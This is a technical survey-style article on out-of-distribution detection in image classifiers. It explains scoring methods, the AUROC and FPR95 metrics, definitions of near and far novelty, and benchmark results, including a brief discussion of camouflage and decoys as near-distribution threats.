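# Near-distribution novelty and why detectors miss decoys and look-alike threats

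## How a novelty detector works and how it is scored

Novelty detection, which researchers mostly call out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, means recognising that an input to a trained machine-learning system is unlike the data the system learned from. A novelty detector works alongside a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes, and flags inputs whose correct class may not be on the list. Inputs from the same classes and conditions as the training data are in-distribution, or familiar, and all others are out-of-distribution, or novel. Detectors usually catch novel inputs that look nothing like the training data (far-OOD) but often miss new kinds of object that resemble it (near-OOD). This is a problem for using them against decoys, modified missiles or faked radar echoes.

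A classifier needs a novelty detector because it cannot reject an input that belongs to none of its classes. Most classifiers assume that inputs after training will come from the same distribution as the training data, which *OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) calls the closed-world assumption. For example, CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, including airplane, bird and truck. A network trained on it has one output for each class and no output for "none of these". Given a picture of an apple, it still returns one of the ten classes, and it may do so with high confidence.

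### From input to verdict

Consider a single image, x. The layers of the network turn it into a list of numbers called features, written φ(x); one mid-sized image network, SwinV2-B, produces 1,024 of them. The last layer then computes a raw score for each class c, the logit, as a weighted sum of the features plus a constant:

$$f_c(x) = w_c^\top \phi(x) + b_c$$

A function called the softmax converts the logits into positive numbers that add up to one, and the class with the largest number becomes the answer:

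$$p(c \mid x) = \frac{e^{f_c(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}}$$

A post-hoc detector uses a trained network's features, logits or softmax output to compute a single number, the novelty score S(x), without changing the network. Under the decision rule in *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), the detector flags an input as novel if S(x) is at or above a threshold λ. Otherwise it accepts the input and keeps the network's class label. Many papers use the opposite sign, so that a high score means familiar, and multiplying by −1 converts between the two.

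Engineers usually set the threshold λ using familiar data alone, placing it so that 95% of a set of familiar inputs score below it. About 5% of later familiar inputs will then raise false alarms, provided they resemble the ones used for tuning. The share of novel inputs that also score below λ, and therefore pass, is still unknown at this stage. This share is called the miss rate at 95% retention.

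### Three families of score

The oldest of the common scores uses the softmax output directly. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed treating an input as suspect when its largest class probability is low:

$$S(x) = -\max_c \, p(c \mid x)$$

They acknowledged that these "probabilities" can't be taken at face value. When they fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, it gave its chosen digit an average probability of 91%. The score was still useful for ranking inputs, because real digits mostly scored higher than the noise.

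Part of the trouble is that the softmax depends only on the gaps between logits. Suppose a three-class network gives one image the logits 10, 4 and 2, and another image 5, −1 and −3. The gaps are identical, so the leading class gets 99.7% both times, although the network responded much more strongly to the first image. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, keep the overall level by using a quantity called the energy:

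$$S(x) = -\log \sum_c e^{f_c(x)}$$

The energies of the two images above are about −10 and −5, so the second now counts as more novel. (The full formula has a temperature parameter, here set to 1.) Liu and colleagues give a real example from a CIFAR-10 network. A familiar photograph and a novel picture of a house number had top softmax probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99, which no sensible threshold would separate, but their energies were −11.19 and −7.11. Switching from softmax to energy cut the average miss rate over six novel datasets from 51% to 33%.

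Distance scores go back a step further, to the features. The idea is to record where the training examples lie in feature space and to measure how far a new input falls from them. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, compute the average feature vector μ_c of each class and a single covariance matrix Σ, pooled over all classes, which describes how features vary around those averages. The score is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class average:

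$$S(x) = \min_c \, (\phi(x)-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (\phi(x)-\mu_c)$$

The matrix Σ⁻¹ gives a deviation more weight along directions in which familiar examples vary less.

The Mahalanobis score treats every class as a Gaussian cloud of the same shape, but real features often don't fit this assumption. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, found that in many networks the length of the feature vector varies far more than the assumption allows. Inputs with short feature vectors then get low novelty scores whether or not they are familiar, so even a plain black image can pass as familiar. They fix this by dividing each feature vector by its length before any other computation. With SwinV2-B, this lowered the miss rate on one carefully cleaned set of novel images from 58.2% to 31.3%.

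A different way round the problem is to assume no shape at all. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, also scale the feature vectors to unit length, then measure the distance from the new input to its k-th closest training example:

$$S(x) = \lVert z(x) - z_{(k)} \rVert, \qquad z(x) = \frac{\phi(x)}{\lVert \phi(x) \rVert}$$

Here z₍ₖ₎ is the scaled feature vector of the k-th nearest neighbour, with k = 50 for CIFAR-10. Using the k-th neighbour instead of the nearest prevents one stray training example from making a novel input look familiar. With an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network, this method missed 29% of novel images on average, compared with 38% for the Mahalanobis score without the length correction.

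None of these results settles which family is best. Müller and Hein ran the scores on 44 networks trained to recognise the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection, and averaged over five novel datasets:

| Score | What it reads | Average miss rate at 95% retention |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | Softmax output | 52.7% |
| Energy | Logits | 53.0% |
| Nearest neighbour | Features, scaled to unit length | 48.9% |
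| Mahalanobis | Features | 42.5% |
| Mahalanobis++ | Features, scaled to unit length | 34.9% |

The energy score's large gain on CIFAR-10 is absent here, and the order of nearest neighbour and Mahalanobis is reversed. How well a score performs depends heavily on the network it is used with, so a result from one network is weak evidence of how the score will perform on another.

### Counting the errors

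Suppose a detector examines 1,000 familiar and 1,000 novel inputs, and its miss rate at 95% retention is 65%. It flags 50 of the familiar inputs and 350 of the novel ones, and accepts the remaining 950 familiar and 650 novel inputs. Each of the 650 novel inputs then receives the label of a known class, with nothing to distinguish it from the 950 familiar ones.

Published tests have found miss rates near 65%. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) reports an average miss rate of 66.5% for the softmax score across 14 ImageNet networks and three novel datasets. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026), Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues collected 655 images from ImageNet's validation set that were mislabeled and belong to none of its classes. They tested 21 post-hoc detectors on eight trained classifiers, and the best combination missed 64.4% of these images.

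The example has equal numbers of novel and familiar inputs, which makes the alarms look more trustworthy than they would be in most real uses, where novel inputs are rare. With 10 novel inputs among 1,000 familiar ones, the same detector would raise 50 false alarms and catch three or four of the novel inputs, so only about one alarm in fifteen would be genuine. The miss rate would not change, because it is the share of novel inputs that the detector misses.

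The other standard measure, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), doesn't require choosing a threshold. The curve plots the share of novel inputs caught against the share of familiar inputs flagged as the threshold moves from strict to lax. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen novel input gets a higher novelty score than a randomly chosen familiar one, with ties counting half. The example has a million such pairs, and AUROC is the fraction the detector orders correctly. A detector that guesses at random scores about 50%, and one that separates novel from familiar inputs perfectly scores 100%.

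AUROC is convenient for comparing detectors, but it can make a detector look better than it performs at a particular threshold. Hendrycks and Gimpel offered a rough scale, which they called debatable, that rates an AUROC of 80% to 90% as good. In *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023) tested ODIN, a refinement of the softmax score, on a CIFAR-10 network with house numbers as the novel inputs. ODIN's AUROC was 89.9%, but at the threshold that flagged 5% of familiar images, it missed 50.9% of the house numbers. Tuning the threshold on a separate set of novel images lowered the miss rate to 17.0% but raised false alarms to 19.6% of familiar images. Which setting is better depends on how harmful a miss is compared with a false alarm, which AUROC does not take into account. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues also insist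 that the threshold must not depend on the novel inputs used for the final test, since nobody using a detector in practice has those in advance.

### Two meanings of "FPR95"

Most papers report errors at a fixed threshold as FPR95 or FPR@95, the false-positive rate at a 95% true-positive rate. The name can mislead readers because its meaning depends on which inputs the paper treats as "positive".

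Rozumnyi and colleagues treat familiar inputs as the positives. The threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar inputs, a false positive is a novel input that gets accepted, and FPR95 is the miss rate defined above. *In or Out?* (2023) uses the same definition, as do most of the source papers for the scores described here. In OpenOOD v1.5, Zhang and colleagues treat novel inputs as the positives. The threshold is then set to flag 95% of novel inputs, a false positive is a familiar input that gets flagged, and FPR95 is the share of familiar inputs flagged at that threshold.

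Neither figure can be calculated from the other. The earlier detector accepts 650 of 1,000 novel inputs. To catch 950 of the 1,000, its operator must lower the threshold until only 50 novel inputs score below it. The number of familiar inputs this flags depends on where the missed novel inputs score relative to the familiar ones. Two hypothetical detectors show how much that number can vary. With detector A, 600 of the missed novel inputs score just under the original threshold, in a band that holds only 50 familiar inputs, so lowering the threshold past that band brings the total number of familiar inputs flagged to 100. With detector B, the 650 missed inputs are evenly mixed among the 950 accepted familiar ones, so catching 600 more of them means flagging about 927 familiar inputs in all.

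| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Novel inputs accepted when 95% of familiar ones are kept | 65% | 65% |
| Familiar inputs flagged when 95% of novel ones are caught | 10% | 93% |
| AUROC, if scores are evenly mixed within each band | 92% | 65% |

Detectors A and B both have an FPR95 of 65% under the definition in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, but under the definition in OpenOOD v1.5, A is excellent, at 10%, and B is close to useless. Comparing A's 10% from one paper with B's 65% from another would therefore compare false alarms with misses.

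The two definitions of FPR95 also require different data. An operator needs only familiar data to set a threshold that keeps 95% of familiar inputs, but needs a sample of the novelties themselves to set one that catches 95% of novel inputs. The version based on catching novel inputs therefore describes a test after the fact, and an operator could not use it to choose a threshold beforehand.

Benchmarks are still inconsistent about which inputs count as positives. OpenOOD's first version, by Yang and colleagues, treated familiar inputs as the positives, and version 1.5 reversed this. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for systems that learn by trial and error, sets its threshold to catch at least 95% of anomalies. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a medical-imaging benchmark, treats novel inputs as the positives but defines FPR95 at the point where 95% of familiar data is correctly classified. Taken literally,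 this would give every detector a score of 5%, so the intended quantity is presumably the miss rate. Swapping the positive class does not change AUROC if the sign of the score is also reversed, as Hendrycks and Gimpel point out.

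## What makes a novelty near or far

A detector's miss rate depends on which novel inputs the test contains. Researchers sort novel inputs into near and far, but they use several rules to do so, and the same dataset can be near under one rule and far under another.

In practice, a novelty is near or far depending on how much the input alone reveals, because a detector receives the input x without its label y. The formal definition of novelty has no such degrees. Zhang and colleagues define novelty over pairs of x and y, and call a distribution out-of-distribution if almost all of its pairs fall where the training distribution has almost no probability. A picture of a car is therefore novel to a classifier of animals, since no car label occurs in its training distribution. A wolf is just as novel to a classifier trained only on cats and dogs, however much it looks like a dog.

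An input can differ from the training data in two ways. A semantic shift changes what the object is, so that its true label is missing from the class list. A covariate shift changes only how the object looks or how it was recorded. A blurred photograph of a dog, for example, has a covariate shift but no semantic shift. Zhang and colleagues count it as in-distribution, and an ideal detector would accept it.

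### Closeness of meaning

The most intuitive rule compares labels, so a new breed of dog is closer to "dog" than a teapot is. In *Toward a Realistic Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Recalcati, Garcea and colleagues (2024) measured this closeness for a classifier trained on the 365 scene types in Places365. They looked up the 1,000 ImageNet classes, which are mostly objects, in WordNet, a dictionary that links concepts into a network, and scored each class's similarity to the scenes by averaging three measures of how close two concepts lie in that network. The simplest measure is one divided by the length of the shortest path between them. Object classes similar enough to a scene counted as familiar, and the rest as novel.

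The number of object classes counted as familiar depended heavily on the threshold, with three settings giving 56, 90 and 140 of the 1,000. When the researchers judged the classes by hand, counting an object as familiar if it typically belongs to one of the scenes, the number rose to 356. WordNet distances capture such relations poorly. For example, a scene classifier that labels a picture of a bed "bedroom" is hardly wrong, even though a bed is not a kind of bedroom.

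For a second collection of scenes, Recalcati and colleagues graded each class by hand from 0 to 3. Grade 0 meant an exact match with a known label, 1 a related meaning, 2 a class that usually contains features typical of a known one, and 3 everything else. Counting grade 2 as familiar instead of novel raised the number of familiar classes from 319 to 351 out of 397. Labels can therefore be used to rank classes by how close they are to known ones, but researchers have to choose where "related" becomes "novel".

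Closeness of meaning is also a poor guide to similarity in appearance. The scene classifier labelled towers, lighthouses and telescopes as bank vaults, though a telescope and a vault have almost nothing in common as concepts. The researchers attributed these errors to the objects' round shape.

### Closeness of style

In the first version of OpenOOD, Yang and colleagues called a novel dataset near if it differed from the training data only by a semantic shift, and far if it also had an obvious covariate shift. For a classifier of handwritten digits, they put small greyscale pictures of clothing in the near group because these share the digits' plain background style, although few people would consider a shirt close to a handwritten digit. They put colour photographs in the far group.

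The rule is sensibly meant to stop a detector from succeeding merely because the novel pictures came from a different kind of source. But it is hard to apply to large photograph collections, because people gather each one somewhat differently. For ImageNet, the near group included iNaturalist, a collection of photographs of living species, and OpenImage-O, a varied set of everyday photographs. The far group held textures, digits and house numbers. Yet iNaturalist turned out to be easy to detect. *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Difference Space* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested ten post-hoc detectors on an ImageNet network, and eight of them separated iNaturalist from ImageNet better than they separated textures.

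### Closeness by shared source

Taking the known and new classes from one dataset removes differences of style more strictly. Yang, Yu and Desell (2025), in *Can We Ignore Labels In Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, call this adjacent OOD detection. They pick some of a dataset's labels at random as the known classes and treat the others as new. In one of their examples, every picture shows a face, and the new classes are facial expressions absent from training. The camera, framing and background don't separate the new classes from the known ones, so the detector has to distinguish them by expression.

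Yang, Yu and Desell designed the test because ordinary benchmarks take known and new classes from different datasets, so a detector can succeed by using features unrelated to the label. Several detectors trained without labels did well on ordinary benchmarks but failed on this test. They also argue that nobody can guarantee that a deployed system will never meet novelties that overlap with its training data as much as those in the test.

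They present the task as new to OOD detection, but researchers in the related field of open-set recognition had long split single datasets in a similar way, for example by training on six CIFAR-10 classes and testing on the other four. The known drawbacks of such splits apply here too. Zhang and colleagues object that splitting leaves fewer classes on both sides, which makes the problem smaller than real ones. Recalcati and colleagues add that splitting requires training a new classifier, so it cannot test one already in use.

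A random split of a dataset's classes also keeps the source of the pictures the same, but the held-out subjects may or may not resemble the known ones. If the split holds out trucks and keeps cars, the novelty is close in both source and subject. If it holds out frogs and keeps mostly vehicles, the novelty shares only its source with the known classes. Adjacent OOD is therefore hardest when the whole dataset shows one kind of thing, such as faces.

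### Closeness defined by difficulty

OpenOOD v1.5 kept sorting novel datasets into near and far by content for the small CIFAR collections. Near sets contain pictures of specific objects, as CIFAR does, and far sets contain digits, textures or scenes. ImageNet's 1,000 classes are so varied that Zhang and colleagues found label meaning too ambiguous to use, so they grouped the novel datasets for ImageNet by how well detectors performed on them. SSB-hard and NINCO became near, while iNaturalist, OpenImage-O and the textures dataset became far. This change of rule moved two datasets from the earlier near group to the far group.

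If researchers label datasets "near" because detectors handle them badly, detectors will score worse on near novelties whatever those novelties look like. The common statement that detectors do worse on near-OOD is then partly true by definition. For this reason, the gap on ImageNet cannot by itself show that resemblance causes the misses. There is still separate reason to think SSB-hard is close, because its classes come from the larger collection that also contains ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The size of the gap is also a finding, as is its presence in any detector invented after the grouping.

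The CIFAR comparisons avoid the circularity because they group datasets by content. Detectors could therefore have done better on the near group, and in one case they did. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, the softmax score had an AUROC of 80.3% on near sets and 77.8% on far ones. Adjacent splits also avoid the circularity because the new classes are chosen at random.

An even cleaner comparison keeps the novel pictures fixed and changes what the classifier learned. Long and colleagues trained one network to tell 100 dog breeds apart. For another, they merged the same breeds into a single class, "dog", and added 99 classes of other things. They then tested whether 15 detectors could separate 26 unseen breeds from the 100 familiar ones. AUROC ranged from 59% to 77% with the network that had learned breeds, but only from 50% to 53%, which is close to guessing, with the network that had learned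 only "dog". The two networks differed in more than their labels, because the second also saw pictures of other things. Even so, the same unseen breeds, which no one had chosen for being difficult, were much harder to detect with a network that had not been trained to tell dogs apart.

### Graded measures

Near and far are the ends of a scale, and some researchers have tried to measure positions on it. In 2020 Winkens and colleagues proposed the confusion log probability, which measures how readily classifiers mistake novel inputs for known classes. *Understanding the properties and limitations of contrastive learning for Out-of-Distribution detection* (2022) uses a version computed for each known class k. Several classifiers each give a probability that the novel input x belongs to class k, and c_k(x) is the average of these. The measure averages c_k(x) over the whole novel dataset D and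 takes the logarithm:

$$\mathrm{CLP}_k(D) = \log\left(\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} c_k(x)\right)$$

Suppose the classifiers give "truck" an average probability of 20% for pictures of buses and 0.1% for pictures of apples. The natural logarithms of these probabilities are about −1.6 and −6.9, so buses are much closer to trucks than apples are.

The 2022 paper puts the border between near and far at 6.5, which is a convention. Log probabilities are never positive, so 6.5 is presumably an absolute value, corresponding to an average probability of about 0.15%. The paper labels a dataset near or far if the values for all known classes fall on one side of the border, and "near & far" if they fall on both. The mixed label is useful because a new object can resemble one known class and none of the others.

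Confusion is measured with separate classifiers rather than the detectors under test, which makes the measure less circular. It is still partly circular, because a softmax detector uses much the same probabilities. If the classifiers know only the familiar classes, their probabilities add up to one even for random noise, so every input appears to resemble some familiar class. Training them on the new classes too avoids this, but requires labelled examples of the novelty. The measure can therefore describe a benchmark afterwards, but an operator can't use it to predict how close the next unknown object will be.

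Long and colleagues instead measure whether a network's features hold enough information to separate familiar images from novel ones. They freeze the network and train a simple linear classifier, or probe, to do this, using half of the novel dataset as examples. The probe's AUROC was 96.8% for SSB-hard and 97.1% for OpenImage-O, so the two are about equally distinct from the familiar data once examples of each are available. The ten detectors, which had no such examples, reached only 64% to 77% on SSB-hard and 85% to 94% on OpenImage-O. NINCO had a lower probe score than SSB-hard, 93.6%, although every detector did better on it. The difference between those two probe scores may mean little, because SSB-hard is about eight times larger and gave its probe more training images. SSB-hard's classes are still near for the detectors, even though the features hold enough information to tell them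 apart from familiar ones.

### Near to a person and near to a model

The dog experiment suggests that closeness in a network's features depends on what the network learned to distinguish. Long and colleagues make this exact for a simple case, a linear classifier whose classes are Gaussian clouds of equal spread with centres μ₁ to μₖ. They define the semantic difference space as all directions that can be built from the differences between those centres:

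$$\mathcal{S} = \mathrm{span}\{\mu_1-\mu_2,\ \ldots,\ \mu_{k-1}-\mu_k\}$$

Every direction at right angles to the semantic space belongs to the covariate space, and training leads the classifier to ignore these directions. If the centre of a new class differs from that of a known class only in these directions, the classifier produces the same outputs for both, however large the difference is. Whether a shift is semantic or covariate therefore depends on which classes the network is trained to distinguish. For example, a change of background is a covariate shift for a network that classifies objects but a semantic shift for one that classifies scenes.

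Long and colleagues tested the idea on real pictures that carry two labels, one for the object and one for the style, such as painting or sketch. They trained one network to name the objects and another to name the styles of the same pictures. The softmax score then gave these AUROCs:

| What was new in the test | Network that names objects | Network that names styles |
|---|---|---|
| New objects in familiar styles | 73% | 51% |
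| Familiar objects in a new style, clip art | 53% | 85% |

Each network almost entirely failed to detect the change that the other detected. The split was less clear when the new style was rough line drawings, which the object network also detected fairly well, at 80%. Real networks respond to style more than the linear theory predicts.

Similarity as measured by a general-purpose model can differ even more from human judgment. De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2026), in *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus*, examined four collections that earlier work had treated as far from ImageNet: iNaturalist, textures, and two sets of scenes called SUN and Places. They used CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with text, to measure how similar each test picture's features were to those of its closest match among 25,000 ImageNet photographs. They then set a threshold that accepted 95% of other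 ImageNet photographs. Between 93.7% and 99.3% of the pictures in the four collections also passed, so by this measure they were about as close to ImageNet as its own photographs.

Duplication explains at least one case, since the same photograph of an igloo appears in both Places and ImageNet's validation set. De la Jara and colleagues do not treat the pass rates as an estimate of duplicates or conclude that the collections are impossible to tell apart. Their own checks support that caution, because two detectors that compare CLIP's image features with text descriptions missed 43% and 26% of the pictures in the same four collections, far fewer than the nearest-neighbour test let through. Whether a novelty is near in feature space therefore depends on both the network and the way distance is measured, so a description of it as near has to include both.

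### Known or new, familiar or strange

Whether an object belongs to a known class and whether it looks familiar are separate questions. The table shows the possible combinations and the result each would get from a detector that responds only to unfamiliar appearance.

| | Familiar appearance | Strange appearance |
|---|---|---|
| Known class | An ordinary truck: accepted, correctly | A truck painted with bold stripes: flagged, a false alarm |
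| New class | A decoy, or a new variant of a known missile: accepted, a miss | A grossly foreign input, such as an apple shown to a vehicle classifier: flagged, correctly |

Such a detector is right when appearance and class agree, and wrong in the other two cases. Changing its threshold cannot correct both errors, because the striped truck looks stranger than the decoy and gets a higher novelty score. Any threshold low enough to flag the decoy also flags the truck.

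Whether the missile variant is a new class depends on the class list, as it did for the unseen dog breeds. The variant is new only if the classifier is supposed to distinguish it from the original. A decoy, which imitates a real target, is new to any list that contains only real targets.

Existing detectors behave much like the one in the table. Long and colleagues tested ten detectors on pictures of ImageNet's known classes that were either damaged, for example by blur or noise, or in unusual artistic styles. All ten separated the damaged pictures from ordinary ImageNet photographs better than they separated SSB-hard's new classes from those photographs, and nine did so for the artistic pictures. When Zhang and colleagues added altered pictures of known classes to the familiar images in their near-OOD test on ImageNet, the AUROC of most detectors fell by more than 10 points.

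It is debatable whether an alarm in the known-but-strange cell is an error. Zhang and colleagues count it as one because a person would still recognise an altered dog as a dog, and because a classifier that rejects such inputs loses the chance to identify them. But the classifier may misidentify them anyway. In Long and colleagues' tests, a network correctly named 69% of objects in familiar styles but only 14.5% in rough line drawings. An alarm on those drawings would have correctly signalled a high risk of error, even though the objects belonged to known classes.

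The striped truck is a real case. Chapple's *Zebra Trucks* (4 June 2026) reported that Russian military vehicles in Ukraine carried patterns resembling the dazzle camouflage that broke up the outlines of ships in the First World War. The paint is meant to confuse the image recognition in Ukrainian drones. RNL's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026), from the Radionavigation Laboratory at the University of Texas, quotes engineer Todd Humphreys as saying that it "pushes the vehicles 'out of distribution'". He means that they no longer look like the training pictures. Under Zhang and colleagues' definition, a striped truck is still in-distribution, because "truck" is on the class list and only its appearance has changed.

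Humphreys expects any one pattern to work only briefly. Ukraine can retrain its classifier on thousands of pictures of striped vehicles, which moves them into the known and familiar cell, and Russia can then change the paint. The stripes may not help much even at first. Novak (2026), in *Ovako odsad izgledaju ruska vojna vozila*, reports that many people doubt the tactic because human operators still take part in the key decisions. RNL's *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026) notes that people still fly the drones remotely and can see that a striped truck is a truck.

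A decoy succeeds if its novelty score is low enough for the classifier to accept it as a target. A truck painted with stripes can instead benefit from a high score, but only if the drone ignores everything novel. If the drone refers novel objects to its operator, the stripes draw attention to the truck.

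## What the benchmarks show about near and far novelties

Researchers still compare detectors on the near and far sets of OpenOOD v1.5, which Zhang and colleagues released in 2023. Pasarkar and Dieng (2026), in *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, use the same sets and simply gloss near as "hard" and far as "easy". The benchmark has four familiar datasets, each with its own novel ones:

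| Familiar dataset | Near sets | Far sets |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | Handwritten digits, house numbers, textures, scenes |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | The same four |
| ImageNet-200 | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O |
| ImageNet-1K | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O |

CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet are collections of small photographs with 100 and 200 classes. ImageNet-1K has 1,000 classes, and ImageNet-200 is a subset of it that needs less computing power. SSB-hard has 49,000 images from 980 classes of ImageNet-21K, the larger collection that ImageNet-1K comes from. NINCO has 5,879 images, which researchers checked by hand so that none shows an object from an ImageNet-1K class.

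Zhang and colleagues tested about 40 methods. Some are post-hoc scores, and others change how the network learns, for example by adding distorted copies of the training pictures or showing it examples from outside the known classes. To keep the comparison fair, they tuned each method on separate validation pictures and removed the images of familiar objects that they knew of from the CIFAR tests, including 1,203 from Tiny ImageNet. They also ensured that the outside examples used in training shared no class with the test sets. The first version of OpenOOD allowed this overlap, which turned novelty detection into ordinary classification.

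### Far scores rose faster than near scores

The 2023 results on ImageNet-1K come from ResNet-50, a standard mid-sized image network. The table gives the AUROC averaged over the sets in each group.

| Detector | Near | Far |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax score | 76.0% | 85.2% |
| Energy | 75.9% | 89.5% |
| Nearest neighbour | 71.1% | 90.2% |
| ViM | 72.1% | 92.7% |
| ReAct | 77.4% | 93.7% |
| ASH | 78.2% | 95.7% |

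Before computing an energy score, ReAct caps unusually large feature values and ASH removes most of the small ones. ViM combines the logits with a measure of how much of the feature vector lies outside the main directions of the familiar data.

ASH ordered more pairs correctly than the softmax score did, mostly on the far sets. The share of wrongly ordered pairs there fell from 14.8% to 4.3%, a reduction of 71%. On the near sets it fell from 24.0% to 21.8%, a reduction of 9%.

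Zhang and colleagues describe near and far scores as roughly proportional, with near scores rising more slowly. That holds for the overall trend, but detectors with better far scores did not always have better near scores. Of the 18 other post-hoc detectors in their ImageNet-1K results, 14 beat the softmax score on the far sets but only 6 did on the near sets. Eight, including ViM and nearest neighbour, did better than the softmax score on far novelties but worse on near ones.

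Zhang and colleagues suggest that the gap exists partly because near novelties are harder to detect and partly because researchers had mostly designed and tested their methods on far sets. The circular grouping of the ImageNet sets must also explain part of it.

The CIFAR grouping isn't circular, and its gap between near and far sets is less regular. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, the softmax score had an AUROC of 88.0% on near sets and 90.7% on far ones. On CIFAR-100, as mentioned earlier, the softmax score did better on near sets than on far ones, and so did at least nine other methods, including the energy score. ViM did better on far sets there, with 75.0% on near and 81.7% on far. So pictures of digits or textures aren't always easy to detect, even though they look nothing like the training data.

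Outlier exposure, one of the nine methods, trains the network on outside examples. It reached 88.3% on near sets and 81.4% on far ones, but it had an unusual advantage because its outside examples came from ImageNet classes and resembled Tiny ImageNet, one of the two near sets.

An average over many novel sets can hide a failure on the near ones. In *Geometry over Density*, Li, Qin and colleagues (2026) built a detector from a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from pictures. The detector needs only about 100 familiar pictures for each new task. Its average AUROC over 12 pairs of datasets was 93.7%, but with CIFAR-10 as familiar and CIFAR-100 as novel, it was 54.7%, close to guessing. The other 11 pairs averaged 97.2%. The eight rival methods scored between 48% and 59% on the same near pair. All of these methods model the pictures themselves instead of using a classifier.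 The softmax score's 88.0% on CIFAR-10's near sets suggests that a classifier trained on the labels makes this kind of novelty much easier to detect.

### Newer detectors on the same networks

Detectors newer than the ImageNet grouping are a fairer test of the gap. In November 2026, Shin and Kim's *Don't Replace, Complement* tested 18 detectors, old and new, each alone and then combined with PLUS, a score that measures how unusual an input is for its predicted class.

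Mahalanobis++, from 2025, is one of the newer detectors. On its own, it had near AUROCs of 75% to 80% on the three standard OpenOOD networks and far AUROCs of 93% to 95%. Adding PLUS raised the near AUROC of every detector on all seven networks that Shin and Kim tried, 126 combinations in total. The best near results on the three standard networks were:

| Network | Combination | Near AUROC | Far AUROC |
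|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | Relative Mahalanobis + PLUS | 81.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50 | ASH + PLUS | 81.3% | 95.6% |
| Swin-T | GEN + PLUS | 81.6% | 91.8% |

ViT-B/16 and Swin-T are transformers, a newer design than ResNet-50. Relative Mahalanobis subtracts the distance to the familiar data as a whole from the distance to the nearest class. GEN measures how evenly the softmax output is spread over the classes.

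PLUS raised the best near AUROC by 1.4 to 3.2 points, depending on the network, but near performance has hardly improved since 2023. Zhang and colleagues had already reached 82.2% on near sets and 96.1% on far ones by combining ASH with a ResNet-50 trained with AugMix, which mixes distorted copies of each training picture. Shin and Kim trained their network differently, so the comparison is not exact, but it does show that a near AUROC slightly above 80% is not new for a network of this size.

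Shin and Kim also report FPR95, which OpenOOD v1.5 defines as the share of familiar images flagged when the threshold catches 95% of novel ones. For the three combinations in the table, it was 61% to 63% on near sets and 19% to 30% on far sets. An operator who wanted to catch 95% of near novelties would therefore get false alarms on most of the familiar images.

The near average combines two image sets of quite different difficulty. The same three combinations had AUROCs of 75% to 78% on SSB-hard but 85% to 88% on NINCO. Part of that difference may arise because some of SSB-hard's supposedly novel images show familiar objects.

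### Whether stronger networks close the gap

The three standard networks were trained only on ImageNet-1K, and much stronger ones now exist, but a newer design alone is not enough to improve novelty detection. Zhang and colleagues found that transformers had no clear advantage over ResNet-50 at detecting novel images when both had the same training data, although the transformers classified familiar images about five percentage points more accurately.

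Training on more data brought larger gains. Zhang and colleagues also tested DINOv2, a network trained on a very large collection of unlabeled pictures. They left the network unchanged and trained only a linear classifier on its features. DINOv2 with this classifier did better than an ordinary ImageNet network of the same design on both near and far sets. CLIP clearly improved far detection, but its near results were mixed.

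Rozumnyi and colleagues ran a larger test in September 2026. Their strongest classifier on familiar images was EVA02-L, which was trained first to fill in hidden parts of images, then on the labels of ImageNet-21K and finally on those of ImageNet-1K. The table compares its miss rates at 95% retention with those of ResNet-50. Each figure is for whichever of 21 post-hoc detectors did best on that set. Nobody could make that choice in advance for an unknown novelty, so the figures make both networks look better than they would in practice.

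| Novel set | OpenOOD group | ResNet-50 | EVA02-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist plants | Far | 31.4% | 1.2% |
| OpenImage-O | Far | 44.9% | 5.8% |
| Textures | Far | 33.7% | 21.2% |
| NINCO | Near | 59.4% | 16.9% |
| SSB-hard | Near | 73.1% | 33.1% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | Not in OpenOOD | 80.2% | 65.0% |

The stronger network cut misses on two established near sets, by 72% on NINCO and 55% on SSB-hard. Its AUROC was 96.7% on NINCO and 92.7% on SSB-hard, compared with 75% to 88% for the best combinations on the standard networks. The low near scores in OpenOOD therefore reflect the networks' limited training rather than a general limit on detection.

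EVA02-L's earlier training may have helped it on SSB-hard. The benchmark's classes come from ImageNet-21K, whose labels EVA02-L had learned before it was trained on the list of 1,000, so the classes were new only to its final classifier. DINOv3-7B, which is about 22 times larger and learned its features without labels, provides some support for this explanation. It did nearly as well as EVA02-L on NINCO, missing 18.1%, but missed 51.4% of SSB-hard. But four smaller networks that had learned ImageNet-21K's labels also missed 42% to 50% of SSB-hard, so knowing the labels cannot be the whole explanation.

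The table also shows that NINCO, a near set, is easier than Textures, a far one, for EVA02-L. The same is true for DINOv3-7B and one other of the eight networks that Rozumnyi and colleagues tested in detail. Textures is easier for the other five. A closer look at the Textures images suggests that strong networks have not overturned OpenOOD's grouping, despite these results.

### Familiar objects among the novel images

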